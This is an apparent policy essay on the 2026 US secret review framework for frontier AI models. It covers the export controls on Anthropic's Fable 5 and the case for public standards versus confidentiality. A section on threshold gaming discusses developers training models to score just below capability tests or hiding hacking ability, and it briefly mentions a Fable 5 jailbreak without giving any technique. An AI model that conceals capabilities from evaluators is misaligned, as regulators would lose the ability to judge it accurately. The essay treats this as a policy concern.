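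The halt came while CAISI was losing independence. According to the same report, CAISI has no permanent director, and two former officials said that the administration had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Officials have renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others hope that closer ties to the White House will bring the unit more influence and a budget above its current $10 million a year. Regular published reports would help outsiders judge which side is right. They would also let the public check companies' claims about CAISI's views, such as Anthropic's statement that the unit had praised Fable 5's safeguards.

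### GPT-5.6 and the dispute over consent

The government reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before the framework was finished. OpenAI showed officials the models and its release plans. On June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, it launched them only as a limited preview. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had "shared with the government." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, which followed the next day.

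It is unclear who chose the partners. OpenAI's wording suggests that it told officials who they were, but the Yicai article reports that officials had to approve each one. OpenAI still controlled who could use its product if it only had to inform the government. Requiring approval for each partner would be close to export licensing, but without an application procedure or a legal duty to explain a refusal.

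Several observers concluded that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the GPT-5.6 preview as evidence that the government had not just singled out Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), said the events of June confirmed an earlier prediction that the order's voluntary programme would amount to compulsory approval. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in the subtitle of *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), described the framework as voluntary but with "mandatory implications."

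The Center for American Progress contends that OpenAI's agreement was not a free choice, whether or not the framework contains penalties, because the export controls imposed on Anthropic two weeks earlier were an implicit threat to every other developer. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies have no room to refuse once the White House decides that a model endangers national security. The Center for American Progress adds that secrecy would make favouritism hard to detect. It gives the hypothetical example of an administration that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public would have no way to find out because the list of partners is unpublished.

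The framework also appears to be voluntary. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and OpenAI described what it received as a request. The Congressional Research Service raised the concern that major developers might decline to take part, leaving gaps in the government's knowledge. Some developers may welcome a review, since officials who have already tested a model may be less likely to object to it after launch. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. However, early testing does not guarantee that officials won't object later, as Anthropic found with Fable 5.

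The best test of whether the system is voluntary is what happens to a developer that refuses. The nearest example is Fable 5, although the two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused anything. If the administration's account is right, Anthropic's refusal of a request led to a legal order within days, and other developers have good reason to expect the same if they refuse.

The order's clause against licensing gives developers little protection because it limits what officials may do under section 3, whereas Lutnick relied on export law. The Center for American Progress therefore goes too far in calling the June 2026 letter a "stark contradiction" of the executive order. The letter conflicted with the order's promise of voluntary cooperation, but not with its legal terms. The framework seems voluntary in law, but a developer with a frontier model would take a serious commercial risk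 by declining to join. Publishing the framework could change this assessment if, for example, the text promises that officials will not use export controls against a developer that completes the review, or reserves the right to do so.

### Other agreements with developers

The framework is one of several agreements between the government and AI developers, which differ in how much the public can see. NIST had earlier signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. The public therefore knew that testing could take place but depended on NIST or the companies to disclose the results.

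On September 29, Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) discusses in *What's In A Name?*. ABC News reported in early November that Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" but that the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. A partial answer came on December 3, when Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

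| Arrangement | What developers do | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's earlier testing agreements | Give NIST access to major models before and after release | The companies involved and the purpose | Test results, unless NIST or a company releases them |
| The review framework | Give officials up to 30 days' access and help choose trusted partners | The executive order, and details that people briefed on it gave reporters | The text, the threshold, the participants and the trusted partners |
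| The GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI limited the first release to a small group | OpenAI's announcement and the date of the broad release | The terms of the government's request and its reasons for approving the release |
| The White House Accord | Form safety teams and hire outside auditors | The six companies and the deadlines | How the government will check compliance, beyond the audits |

The Accord is easier for outsiders to monitor than the framework. In January, anyone can ask the six companies whether they have hired an auditor, but only the framework's participants have seen its text, so nobody else can check whether a developer has followed it. The Accord relies largely on companies to police themselves, while the framework puts government officials in a position to delay a product. The government has therefore disclosed more about the arrangement that gives it less power over releases.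 If the Accord's auditors report only to the companies and the government, the public would know that an audit had taken place but not whether the company had passed.

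## The case for confidentiality

The basic argument for keeping parts of a control secret is that anything a government publishes for its own citizens is also available to foreign intelligence services. Officials have rarely defended the secrecy of AI controls at length, so the strongest case for it has to draw on statutes, court rulings and the letter of October 30, 2026, in which the government refused to release the review framework.

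### Secrecy in the law

American law makes secrecy the default for export licences. ECRA, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, requires the Commerce Department to withhold licence applications, its decisions on them, the licences themselves and evidence from investigations, unless the Secretary determines that release is "in the national interest."

The Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* read an earlier version of this rule narrowly, concluding that it kept "certain confidential trade information" from the public but did not stop the Commerce Department from sharing information with other federal agencies. ECRA also gives Commerce no authority to withhold information from Congress or from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

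This default applies less clearly to is-informed letters. The statute protects information "submitted or obtained" during export-control work, which describes what a company sends to BIS better than what BIS orders a company to do. The government could argue that the statute also protects licences, which BIS writes, but a licence gives one applicant permission, whereas a letter imposes a duty. BIS can also publish its view of the law when it wants to. It kept its advisory opinions on cloud software on its website even though the statute protects advisory opinions too.

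FOIA, the freedom-of-information law, has the opposite default. An agency must release a record on request unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4, for example, covers confidential commercial information. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, confirmed that agencies can withhold properly classified information under Exemption 1. But the agency has to justify its claim, and in another case the D.C. Circuit (2025) repeated that an agency's sworn statements are enough only if they give "reasonably specific detail" and neither contrary evidence nor signs of bad faith undermine them.

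A White House official said in August that the government need not broadcast everything unclassified. That is true of most records, because an agency can usually wait until someone asks for them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the framework is not an ordinary record. He said on X that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world," Forlini reported.

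Being legally allowed to withhold something is not in itself a good reason to withhold it. Defenders of confidentiality can give six main reasons, which apply to different items.

| Reason | What it covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting intelligence sources | The evidence, and occasionally the timing of a decision | The rule, the test method, the general reasons and most statistics |
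| Hiding a flaw until someone fixes it | Technical evidence and any test that would reveal the flaw | The rule, the decision, the general reasons and the statistics |
| Preventing people from gaming a threshold | The test method, and perhaps the exact threshold in the rule | The rest of the rule, the reasons, the statistics and most decisions |
| Protecting trade secrets | Company information in the decision and the evidence | The rule, the test method, officials' own reasons and most statistics |
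| Acting quickly | None of the five, beyond a short delay | All five, once the control is in force |
| Bargaining with other states | Reasons that reveal a negotiating position, and plans for future rules | Rules in force, the test method, most decisions and the statistics |

### Intelligence sources and the mosaic argument

Officials who publish their evidence against a buyer may reveal who informed on the buyer or which phone an agency has tapped. Such exposure may endanger the source, and it deprives the agency of whatever it would have learned later. American courts give this concern great weight. In a 2025 case about intelligence records, the judge wrote that the "driving inquiry" was whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods, according to the Justice Department's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025).

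Critics reply that an agency can usually publish its conclusion without revealing its source. In the dispute over Fable 5, the evidence acknowledged by both sides came from researchers at Amazon, so a summary of it would not have exposed a spy. If officials also had intelligence about a China-linked group, they could have withheld that and still published their assessment of the jailbreak. Five Democratic senators proposed a similar division in August. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that they asked the administration to explain its review process in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. The case for keeping the raw evidence secret remains strong, and it can last as long as the source is at risk.

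Under the mosaic argument, this protection also covers facts that look harmless on their own. Suppose BIS refuses three chip sales to a broker, each within days of a meeting at which he discussed a military customer. No single refusal reveals how BIS found out. But if only his accountant attended all three meetings with him, the dates together point to her. An official who approved the release of each date separately could expose her without noticing.

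President Clinton used similar reasoning in a 1996 formal finding on exports of encryption software. He concluded, as recorded in the U.S. Code, that the government could not disclose facts about the foreign availability of such products "without revealing or implicating classified information." An official account of the market might have shown which products American agencies had studied, even though anyone could check whether a shop in Berlin sold encryption software.

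Research on AI security gives the argument some support. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines techniques that improve AI models or make them cheaper to train. These techniques are often compact enough to leak through a conversation, a conference talk or a glimpse of a screen. The report's central principle for protecting them is therefore compartmentalisation, which limits how many people have complete knowledge. An evaluation report that described a few details of a model's training could similarly help a competitor.

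The mosaic argument has no natural limit. Any fact could be the missing piece of something, and the agency can't publicly prove the danger without revealing the other pieces. The October 30 letter shows how far a claim of secrecy can go, since the 60 pages that officials withheld in full presumably include a few sentences that wouldn't help anyone identify a source or break into a computer.

Courts could limit the argument by requiring the agency to say what kind of secret the fact would help reveal, and how. The argument would often pass this test for individual decisions and for statistics about very small groups. It is stronger for frontier AI than for most industries because there are so few developers that even a count of restricted models might identify one of them, unless officials delay or round the figures. The argument is much weaker for keeping the rule itself secret, since a sentence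 telling developers which office to contact is unlikely to help anyone piece together secrets about American intelligence.

### Flaws that nobody has fixed

If officials restrict a model because of a jailbreak, publishing the technique would let anyone use it before the developer can block it. Keeping the technique secret benefits the public and the developer as well as the government. It also reduces accountability only slightly if the secrecy ends once the jailbreak is fixed, because outsiders can then check whether the danger was as serious as officials claimed.

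It is not always obvious when the repair is complete. With Fable 5, Anthropic had to block the jailbreak, and the owners of the software in which the model had found vulnerabilities had to patch them. The technique might also have worked on other companies' models. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. If so, officials had a reason to hide which of their systems were weak. That secrecy could continue for years, because a government always has some weak systems.

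Yet this reason for secrecy weakened within weeks. In a June 26 letter reported by Axios, Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that he had determined appropriate safeguards were in place for the limited return of Mythos 5. When he lifted the controls on both models four days later, Anthropic had already built a filter against the technique. Officials could still have withheld the exact prompts, which might work on a less well-defended model, but they had little reason to withhold a general account of what the jailbreak had let users do. This reason justifies secrecy about technical details until a named repair is finished, but not secrecy about the order or its legal basis.

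### Gaming the threshold

A developer that knows how officials will test its model can train the model to score just below the threshold, as the hydrophone manufacturer could tune its device to the test frequencies. A hostile group might also use the test to improve a hacking tool. Campus Technology warns that detailed offensive benchmarks could give malicious actors "a roadmap" for evaluating or improving their systems.

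The government has applied similar reasoning to vetting people. After President Trump ordered agencies in 2017 to develop uniform standards for vetting foreigners who wanted to enter the country, several agencies withheld all or part of a report on the subject. According to the court opinion in *Council on American-Islamic Relations*, the State Department relied on FOIA's Exemption 7(E), which protects law-enforcement techniques that people could evade if they knew them. An applicant who knows which answers trigger a closer check can prepare different answers.

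Unlike visa applicants, who don't have to decide whether the vetting standard applies to them, AI developers planning a new model need to know whether they will face a review. Secrecy is especially burdensome for developers because the government has chosen to test abilities. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that federal officials had previously relied on thresholds of computing power. Before training begins, a developer can estimate how much computing power it will use, but it can't be sure how good the finished model will be at hacking.

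The Commerce Department publishes thresholds for chip exports, which complicates the case for keeping thresholds secret. In January 2026, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) set public limits for chips that may qualify for case-by-case review of exports to China or Macau. A chip must score below 21,000 on the department's measure of processing performance and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A designer can aim just below these limits. BIS accepted that risk, perhaps because officials can still refuse any individual sale.

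Defenders of secrecy could answer that a chip's speed is much easier to measure accurately than a model's hacking ability, which a developer might hide in a test. That is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a model trained on the answers will get a misleading score. It is a weaker reason to hide the threshold, and how much weaker depends on whether companies evade published thresholds. It does not justify hiding who must apply, what happens during the review or how a developer can challenge the result. Campus Technology observes that without such information, smaller developers and customers cannot tell whether officials apply the rules consistently.

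### Trade secrets and candour

A developer that lets officials test an unreleased model shows them some of its most valuable property. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A competitor that learned a few important techniques could save years of work. Since the review framework is voluntary, a developer that feared leaks could decline to take part, and the government would then know less about the most dangerous models.

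Jenner & Block calls the order's confidentiality and intellectual-property protections "critical" to developers that want to stop their models from spreading further, including through public disclosure requests. Promises of confidentiality may also make companies more honest, because an engineer is more likely to tell officials about an embarrassing failure if competitors and reporters won't find out.

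It is hard to justify keeping the framework's rules private on commercial grounds, because they are not any company's trade secret. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours established companies, since a start-up has to guess what its bigger competitors already know. The government's legal claims also suggest that commercial secrecy does not explain why the framework is private. Bot Mutiny reports that the government did not invoke Exemption 4 for the seven-page document that may be the framework. It did invoke the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but a statement of the government's own terms does not look like information that a company shared.

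The government did invoke Exemption 4 for 28 other records. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, these were mostly emails to AI laboratories about the trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a model. The government said it had derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists. This is a reasonable ground for protecting a hospital or bank that does not want attackers to know which security tools it uses. But if officials decided which customers could have the model, the list also records government decisions. Officials could publish the selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry without naming anyone.

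Congress has already written exceptions into the confidentiality rules for another national-security programme, which covers investment in foreign technology companies. The U.S. Code allows disclosure when the parties consent, and allows officials to release information in the interest of national security, including by publishing anonymised data. A similar rule for AI reviews would let developers speak frankly about their models while officials published their own procedures.

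### Acting faster than rulemaking allows

A general rule takes time to write because officials have to define which products it covers, consult other agencies and anticipate loopholes. A letter is quicker to write because it can name its targets, as the June 2026 letter did with one company and two models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). If officials had been right about a serious and immediate danger, delaying the order for weeks of consultation could have allowed great harm.

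BIS has also used letters to stop the most urgent shipments while it drafts a rule that applies to everyone. In late August 2022, it notified the chip designers Nvidia and AMD of limits on their exports. The public rule followed on October 7, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) recounts. When the two companies later received more letters about sales to China, Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* predicted a broader rule change.

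An agency can act quickly without acting privately. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual requirement to give notice and take comments before making a rule, although its section on emerging technologies separately requires public comment. For example, parts of BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) were in force on October 7, six days before the *Federal Register* printed the rule. BIS had also acknowledged that September that it had sent letters to specific companies about AI chips.

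Keeping letters private can also be unfair to the companies that receive them. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports complaints from some recipients that BIS did not always restrict their competitors. A year earlier, Representative Michael McCaul had asked why only some firms received letters, exemptions or grace periods (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). There may have been good reasons, such as a difference between two chips, but a company that could not see its competitor's letter could not check.

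The need for speed is a good reason for BIS to send a letter, but it does little to justify keeping the letter secret. Announcing a control early could let buyers stock up before it begins, but BIS can prevent this by publishing the letter when it takes effect. Delaying publication by a few days might sometimes help a company shut down a service safely, but BIS needs another reason to keep the letter secret for longer.

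### Bargaining with other states

An export control often works only if other countries adopt a similar one. Suppose the United States offers a country easier access to chips if it inspects its own data centres. If the United States publishes the weakest inspection system it would accept, the other government has no reason to offer more. A public refusal can also make it embarrassing for either side to change its position later.

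ECRA gives this argument some legal support. The information it keeps confidential includes anything "obtained or furnished in connection with any international agreement, treaty, or other obligation." The provision helps foreign governments share sensitive information without worrying that an American company will request a copy.

The need to protect negotiations justifies little secrecy beyond the negotiations themselves. Another country can't match a rule it isn't allowed to read, and Axios reported in August that American allies were among those waiting to see the review framework. Officials could show it to them privately, but companies in those countries would still not know what their governments might ask of them. Officials may also describe a trade concession as a security decision. If a licence for advanced chips was part of a wider deal, the public would need to know that to judge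 it. Confidentiality is reasonable for negotiating positions and for information a foreign government supplied in confidence, but not for controls that companies already have to obey.

### An immature science

A columnist for Semafor argued that the framework has little to disclose so far: "there isn't a ball to hide yet." He acknowledged that secret tests do not inspire confidence and that nobody would accept them for cars or medicines. But he compared today's AI models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and scientific progress. In his view, nobody can certify a model as safe, and the framework is mainly useful for giving the government an early look at new abilities. He also expected officials to want to keep knowledge about offensive hacking private in any case.

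One serious argument against publishing a finished standard is that companies might design their models to pass a poor test and then advertise the result as proof of safety. If officials later found a better test, developers that had spent months preparing for the old one would resist the change. Keeping early drafts private lets officials abandon a bad idea without a public dispute.

However, outsiders are often the most likely to find mistakes in an immature test. Officials could publish it as a draft, with a clear warning that a pass does not mean a model is safe. CAISI published evaluations regularly before officials told it to stop, although the science was no more mature then. The argument from immaturity is also in tension with the argument about gaming, because a test precise enough to guide attackers is probably developed enough for officials to describe its general approach.

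An immature test is also a weak basis for restricting a product. Officials may still have to rely on one in an emergency, because waiting for better science could be more dangerous, but then the affected developer needs to know how uncertain the result is. Much of the framework does not depend on the science. Even without a reliable measure of hacking ability, officials can publish which office leads a review, how long it lasts and where a developer can appeal.

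## The case for public standards

Most critics of the AI controls accept that officials may keep some things secret. They argue that the general standard has to be public even when officials apply it in private, and that people have little obligation to obey a standard they cannot read. The argument has three premises:

1. People can follow a rule only if they can find out what it requires.
2. Officials who never have to state a standard can treat similar cases differently without anyone being able to tell.
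3. Publishing a standard usually reveals far less than publishing how officials applied it in a particular case.

The argument for public standards depends on the claim that a standard reveals little. Without that claim, the same argument would mean that officials had to publish their case files too. Defenders of confidentiality dispute the claim when they warn that developers will game a published threshold.

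### Rules that people can follow

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller tells the story of Rex, an inept king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. The blog post *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists them. Rex can decide every case without rules, or make rules but keep them from the people who must follow them. He can make rules that apply to the past, that nobody understands, that contradict each other or that nobody can obey. He can also change his rules so often that people cannot plan around them, or announce one rule and enforce another. Fuller called making rules known "promulgation". He thought that a ruler who failed completely in any of the eight ways had made no law at all.

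Fuller's claim that these requirements form an "internal morality of law" is controversial, as *Declaring Law* (2025) notes. A cruel rule would still be cruel if a king published it in plain language well before enforcing it. The case for public standards needs only the practical point that a rule can't guide people who have no way of knowing what it is, not Fuller's moral claim.

The two American cases fall short of Fuller's requirements in different ways. In the June 2026 letter, Lutnick told Anthropic, the only company it bound, what it had to do. But when Anthropic released Fable 5 three days earlier, it could not have looked up what would make officials object. In that case, officials came closer to deciding ad hoc than to hiding a rule. The review framework is closer to a hidden rule, because officials finished it and then went over it only with companies they had invited.

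The difference matters because officials can publish a standard only if they have one. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in a June essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that the administration did not seem to know which safety practices would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. If he was right, officials would have had to write a standard before they could meet critics' demands to publish it.

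Fuller allowed for some secrecy, giving the example of research into a new weapon. A legislature can fund that research secretly without asking anyone outside the project to behave differently, whereas a licence requirement exists to change what companies do.

### Treating similar cases alike

Suppose officials stop one developer from releasing a model but let a competitor release one that is equally good at hacking. Under a public standard, the first developer can point to the competitor's model and ask for the same treatment. Without a public standard, officials can pick some difference between the models afterwards and claim it was the reason for their decision.

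The order against Anthropic raised this suspicion. Rozenshtein called the June 2026 letter "standardless" and noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. Officials may still have treated the company fairly, since Fable 5's safeguards might have been weaker than those of other models. But outsiders could not check, because they did not know how strong officials required the safeguards to be.

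*Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), a Yale Law Journal article, argues that giving reasons in public can improve decisions, deter abuse and keep officials closer to legal standards. It examines what happens when those reasons have to stay secret. Officials can also explain a decision privately to a developer, which may help the developer correct a factual mistake. But a private explanation is much less useful for detecting unequal treatment, because the developer can't compare it with the explanations its competitors received.

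A published standard also has to be reasonably precise. The review framework reportedly leaves "national-security risk" undefined, so even if officials published it, they could still apply it to almost any frontier model.

### Secret law

Legal scholars use the term "secret law" for binding rules that a government hides from the public. In *The New Era of Secret Law*, Goitein (2016) counts as law any government pronouncement that officials treat as binding and that sets a standard for future conduct. One of her examples is a May 2006 decision in which a court that sits in secret approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records under the Patriot Act. Although the Act itself was public, this interpretation of it stayed secret until 2013. Congress renewed the Act twice before the public learned of the interpretation, and in 2015 it passed a law to end the programme.

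Secret law is fairly common. Goitein found that 807 of the international agreements the United States made between 2004 and 2014, or 42 per cent, were secret.

Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, compares a secret rule with a sealed search warrant. People accept that a judge may seal a particular warrant, but they would not accept a secret law on when the police may search a house. Goitein endorses a similar principle from the legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser, that officials may sometimes carry out a law in secret but the law itself must be public. Goitein adds that a bad law does more damage than a bad operation because it lasts longer and covers more cases. She also thinks rules rarely need to be secret, since they don't contain the names, dates, targets and sources that make an operation sensitive. These arguments are good support for publishing the procedures for reviewing AI models, but weaker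 support for publishing the hacking test itself.

Goitein rejects the kind of argument a defender of the White House could make, that only the people who have to follow a rule need to know it and that officials went over the framework with developers. A rule addressed to a few people also affects others, who can't ask their representatives to change it if they have never read it. For example, a hospital that wants early access to a model to protect its computers has an interest in the framework, although it develops no models.

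It is debatable whether the AI controls are secret law. The June 2026 letter bound Anthropic but set no standard for other developers. The framework sets a standard of some kind, but developers can legally ignore it. Critics reply that the two work together, because a developer that ignores the framework may receive a letter.

Manes proposes judging a secret rule by five characteristics, which give different results for the two cases.

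| Characteristic | Secrecy is worse when | The June 2026 letter | The review framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| External effects | The rule directly affects the public | Every user lost both models | Delays to new models, if developers feel bound to take part |
| Novelty | Nobody could have foreseen the rule | The first export control on access to an AI model | The executive order announced it and gave an outline |
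| Granularity | Officials disclose few details | The full text became public | The outline is public, but the text is not |
| Duration | The secrecy lasts a long time | Four days | More than four months so far |
| Depth | Few people know that the rule exists | Anthropic announced it within hours | Officials confirmed that it exists |

The letter's worst feature was its sudden and sweeping effect. Publishing the letter on June 12 would not have prevented that, but publishing a standard months earlier might have, because Anthropic would have had warning before it released the model. The framework's secrecy is a problem mainly because it has lasted so long, and officials could end it by releasing the text.

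### Secrets that the public could agree to keep

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), asked how citizens can consent to secrets they do not know. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) explains that Thompson sees the conflict over secrecy as arising within democracy. Voters need information to hold officials to account, but some policies they want will work only in secret. Voters can't approve each secret in advance, because asking them would reveal it.

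*People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* quotes one of Thompson's solutions, "second order publicity about first order secrecy." The public openly decides which kinds of secrets officials may keep, without learning the secrets. For instance, a town can debate and vote on whether its police should use unmarked cars, without publishing the cars' number plates.

Some of the secrecy around AI controls is fairly easy to defend under Thompson's test. When Congress passed ECRA, it openly decided to keep licence applications confidential. In Executive Order 14409, the President announced that the process for testing hacking ability would be classified, although Congress did not vote on this. The secrecy of the framework is harder to defend, because the President did not announce it in the order and the White House has given no reason for it. Officials can cite the Freedom of Information Act, whose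 exemptions Congress passed in public, but only if those exemptions cover the framework.

Under an older test, proposed by Immanuel Kant, an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, could not withstand being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the test applies only to the maxim, which might leave room for keeping the action itself secret. For example, officials could openly admit that they hide test questions to stop developers from training models on the answers. But if they admitted to restricting models to punish companies for criticising them, they could not expect people to accept it.

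In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) argues that it also matters whether people know a secret exists. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that officials are hiding something but not what it is, and deep if they don't know there is anything to ask about. People who know that an agency is withholding photographs of detainee abuse can sue for them or vote against the officials responsible, but nobody will do either if nobody outside the agency suspects the photographs exist.

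Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know about the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. Officials who tell lawyers in another department, or a congressional committee, make a secret shallower even if the public learns nothing. The people they tell may notice problems that a small group of like-minded officials missed, and they represent the public in a different way.

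The framework is a shallow secret, so Protect Democracy was able to sue for it. An is-informed letter that its recipient never mentions is a deep secret, and so is a phone call in which an official asks a developer to delay a model. BIS could make its letters a shallower secret by publishing how many it sends, without naming the companies.

However, the law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon warns that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct. People know that the framework exists but can't tell whether it contains a condition the government has no power to impose.

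### What critics asked for in 2026

Critics of the AI controls turned these principles into specific demands. On August 3, 2026, five Democratic senators sent six senior officials a letter with nine requests and asked for a reply within 30 days (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Two days later, in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) proposed testing the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about it.

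| De Mooy's question | What she wants officials to provide | What the senators requested on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The abilities that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the way the NSA director decides | The process and standards for deciding that a model is risky enough to restrict |
| How long can a review last? | A maximum period, with release by default when it ends | Time limits for decisions, and criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting restrictions |
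| Who gets early access? | Criteria for choosing the approved organisations | Steps to avoid cutting off customers, allies and foreign employees who pose no risk |
| What can a developer do about a decision it thinks is wrong? | Written reasons with narrow redactions, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to another authority | Notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, and reconsideration or appeal |
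| What will the public learn, and when? | Yearly statistics, unclassified summaries for Congress and prompt notice of restrictions | An unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary |

De Mooy's most demanding proposal is to allow a model's release by default when the review period ends. To restrict the model after that, officials would have to name a legal power and explain why they were using it. This would protect developers from indefinite delay. It would also put pressure on reviewers, since a slow or understaffed agency might let a dangerous model go on sale because it had not finished testing.

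De Mooy writes that companies in every other regulated field, including export controls, have at minimum the right to written reasons and an appeal. This overstates their rights under export controls, since Lutnick's June 30 letter did not offer Anthropic a hearing or an appeal.

The senators also raised matters outside De Mooy's five questions. They asked which legal powers officials would use, which agencies would make the decisions, whether independent experts could take part in the testing, and whether the restrictions might encourage people to adopt Chinese models.

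Perhaps the senators' most important request was to know which legal powers supported informal demands on developers and how officials recorded those demands. For example, officials may ask a developer to change a model and mention the possibility of export controls if it refuses. Publishing the framework would not reveal a threat made over the phone, but proper records might.

The left-right coalition that asked the White House to release the framework gave its reasons in a September 9 letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition's 28 members included Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, and Public Citizen, which often campaigns for stricter regulation of business. They accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but argued that the government has an "unequivocal duty" to disclose information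 about its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They added that Congress needs to see the framework while it is writing AI laws.

The argument for public standards supports most of that list, but "operational details" is too broad because it could include server locations.

The Center for American Progress, one of the signatories, is especially worried about favouritism and retaliation. It imagines a president blocking one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family has invested. It also warns that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. It cites the administration's court fight with Anthropic and its executive order against "woke AI" as reasons to take these dangers seriously. This history makes abuse more plausible but does not show that officials have abused the review framework.

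Companies already have an incentive to seek officials' favour. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes advice from the law firm A&O Shearman, which noticed that the executive order contained no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The firm urged companies to approach the relevant agencies and position themselves for selection. If the criteria were published, an excluded company could argue that it met them instead of relying on its contacts. A determined president could still apply the criteria selectively, but this would be easier to prove.

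### How single orders become an unwritten rule

Hoefer explains that each enforcement decision becomes a precedent, and that together these precedents begin to work like a general rule before anyone has defined one. After just one order, Transformer concluded that developers needed the government's permission to release a frontier model, and OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 seemed to confirm this.

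Courts also make law case by case, but judges usually publish their reasons, so a lawyer can argue that a new case is different. A developer that hears about an unexplained order can't argue that its own model is different, so the cautious response is to assume officials would object to that model too. The unwritten rule may therefore become stricter in practice than any official intended.

Hoefer gives another reason to expect the rule to expand. To restrict only models that add to what adversaries can already do, officials have to know what all the other available models can do. Restricting any model with a dangerous ability takes much less work, so agencies may drift towards that broader approach without deciding to. He notes that CAISI can already test models, but that no published standard links its findings to particular restrictions.

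De Mooy fears that White House discretion will become the permanent structure of AI governance, without input from developers, researchers or the public. The events of June are limited evidence, since they involved only two companies and officials eventually allowed both to release their models. But neither release came with criteria that the next developer could use.

### Early cases and emergencies

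Someone has to decide the first case before anyone knows enough to write a good rule. Hoefer accepts that policy on a fast-moving technology often starts with individual decisions because events move faster than rulemaking. A rule written too early can also do lasting harm. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, summarises Ball's view that regulation creates path dependency, so premature rules could cause the outcomes they were meant to prevent.

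Emergencies are a stronger reason for discretion. Hoefer points out that a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread, so officials who wait for proof that a model is dangerous may act too late. They may also face a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

Critics concede much of this. De Mooy considers security reviews before release reasonable in principle and would keep specific technical findings classified. The senators acknowledged that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns, and asked for standards for emergency action rather than an end to it. The Center for American Progress thinks the President may need a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Rozenshtein notes that, days before the order, even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called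 for a power to block dangerous models, along with protection against favouritism.

The critics think officials who act in an emergency should still explain themselves afterwards. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight objected that the administration had chosen "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had." After Lutnick lifted the controls, officials could have published a short account of what kind of jailbreak justifies suspending a model. They might have made mistakes, but developers could have planned around a provisional standard, and outside experts could have pointed out its flaws. De Mooy would give officials explicit authority to update their criteria as the technology changes.

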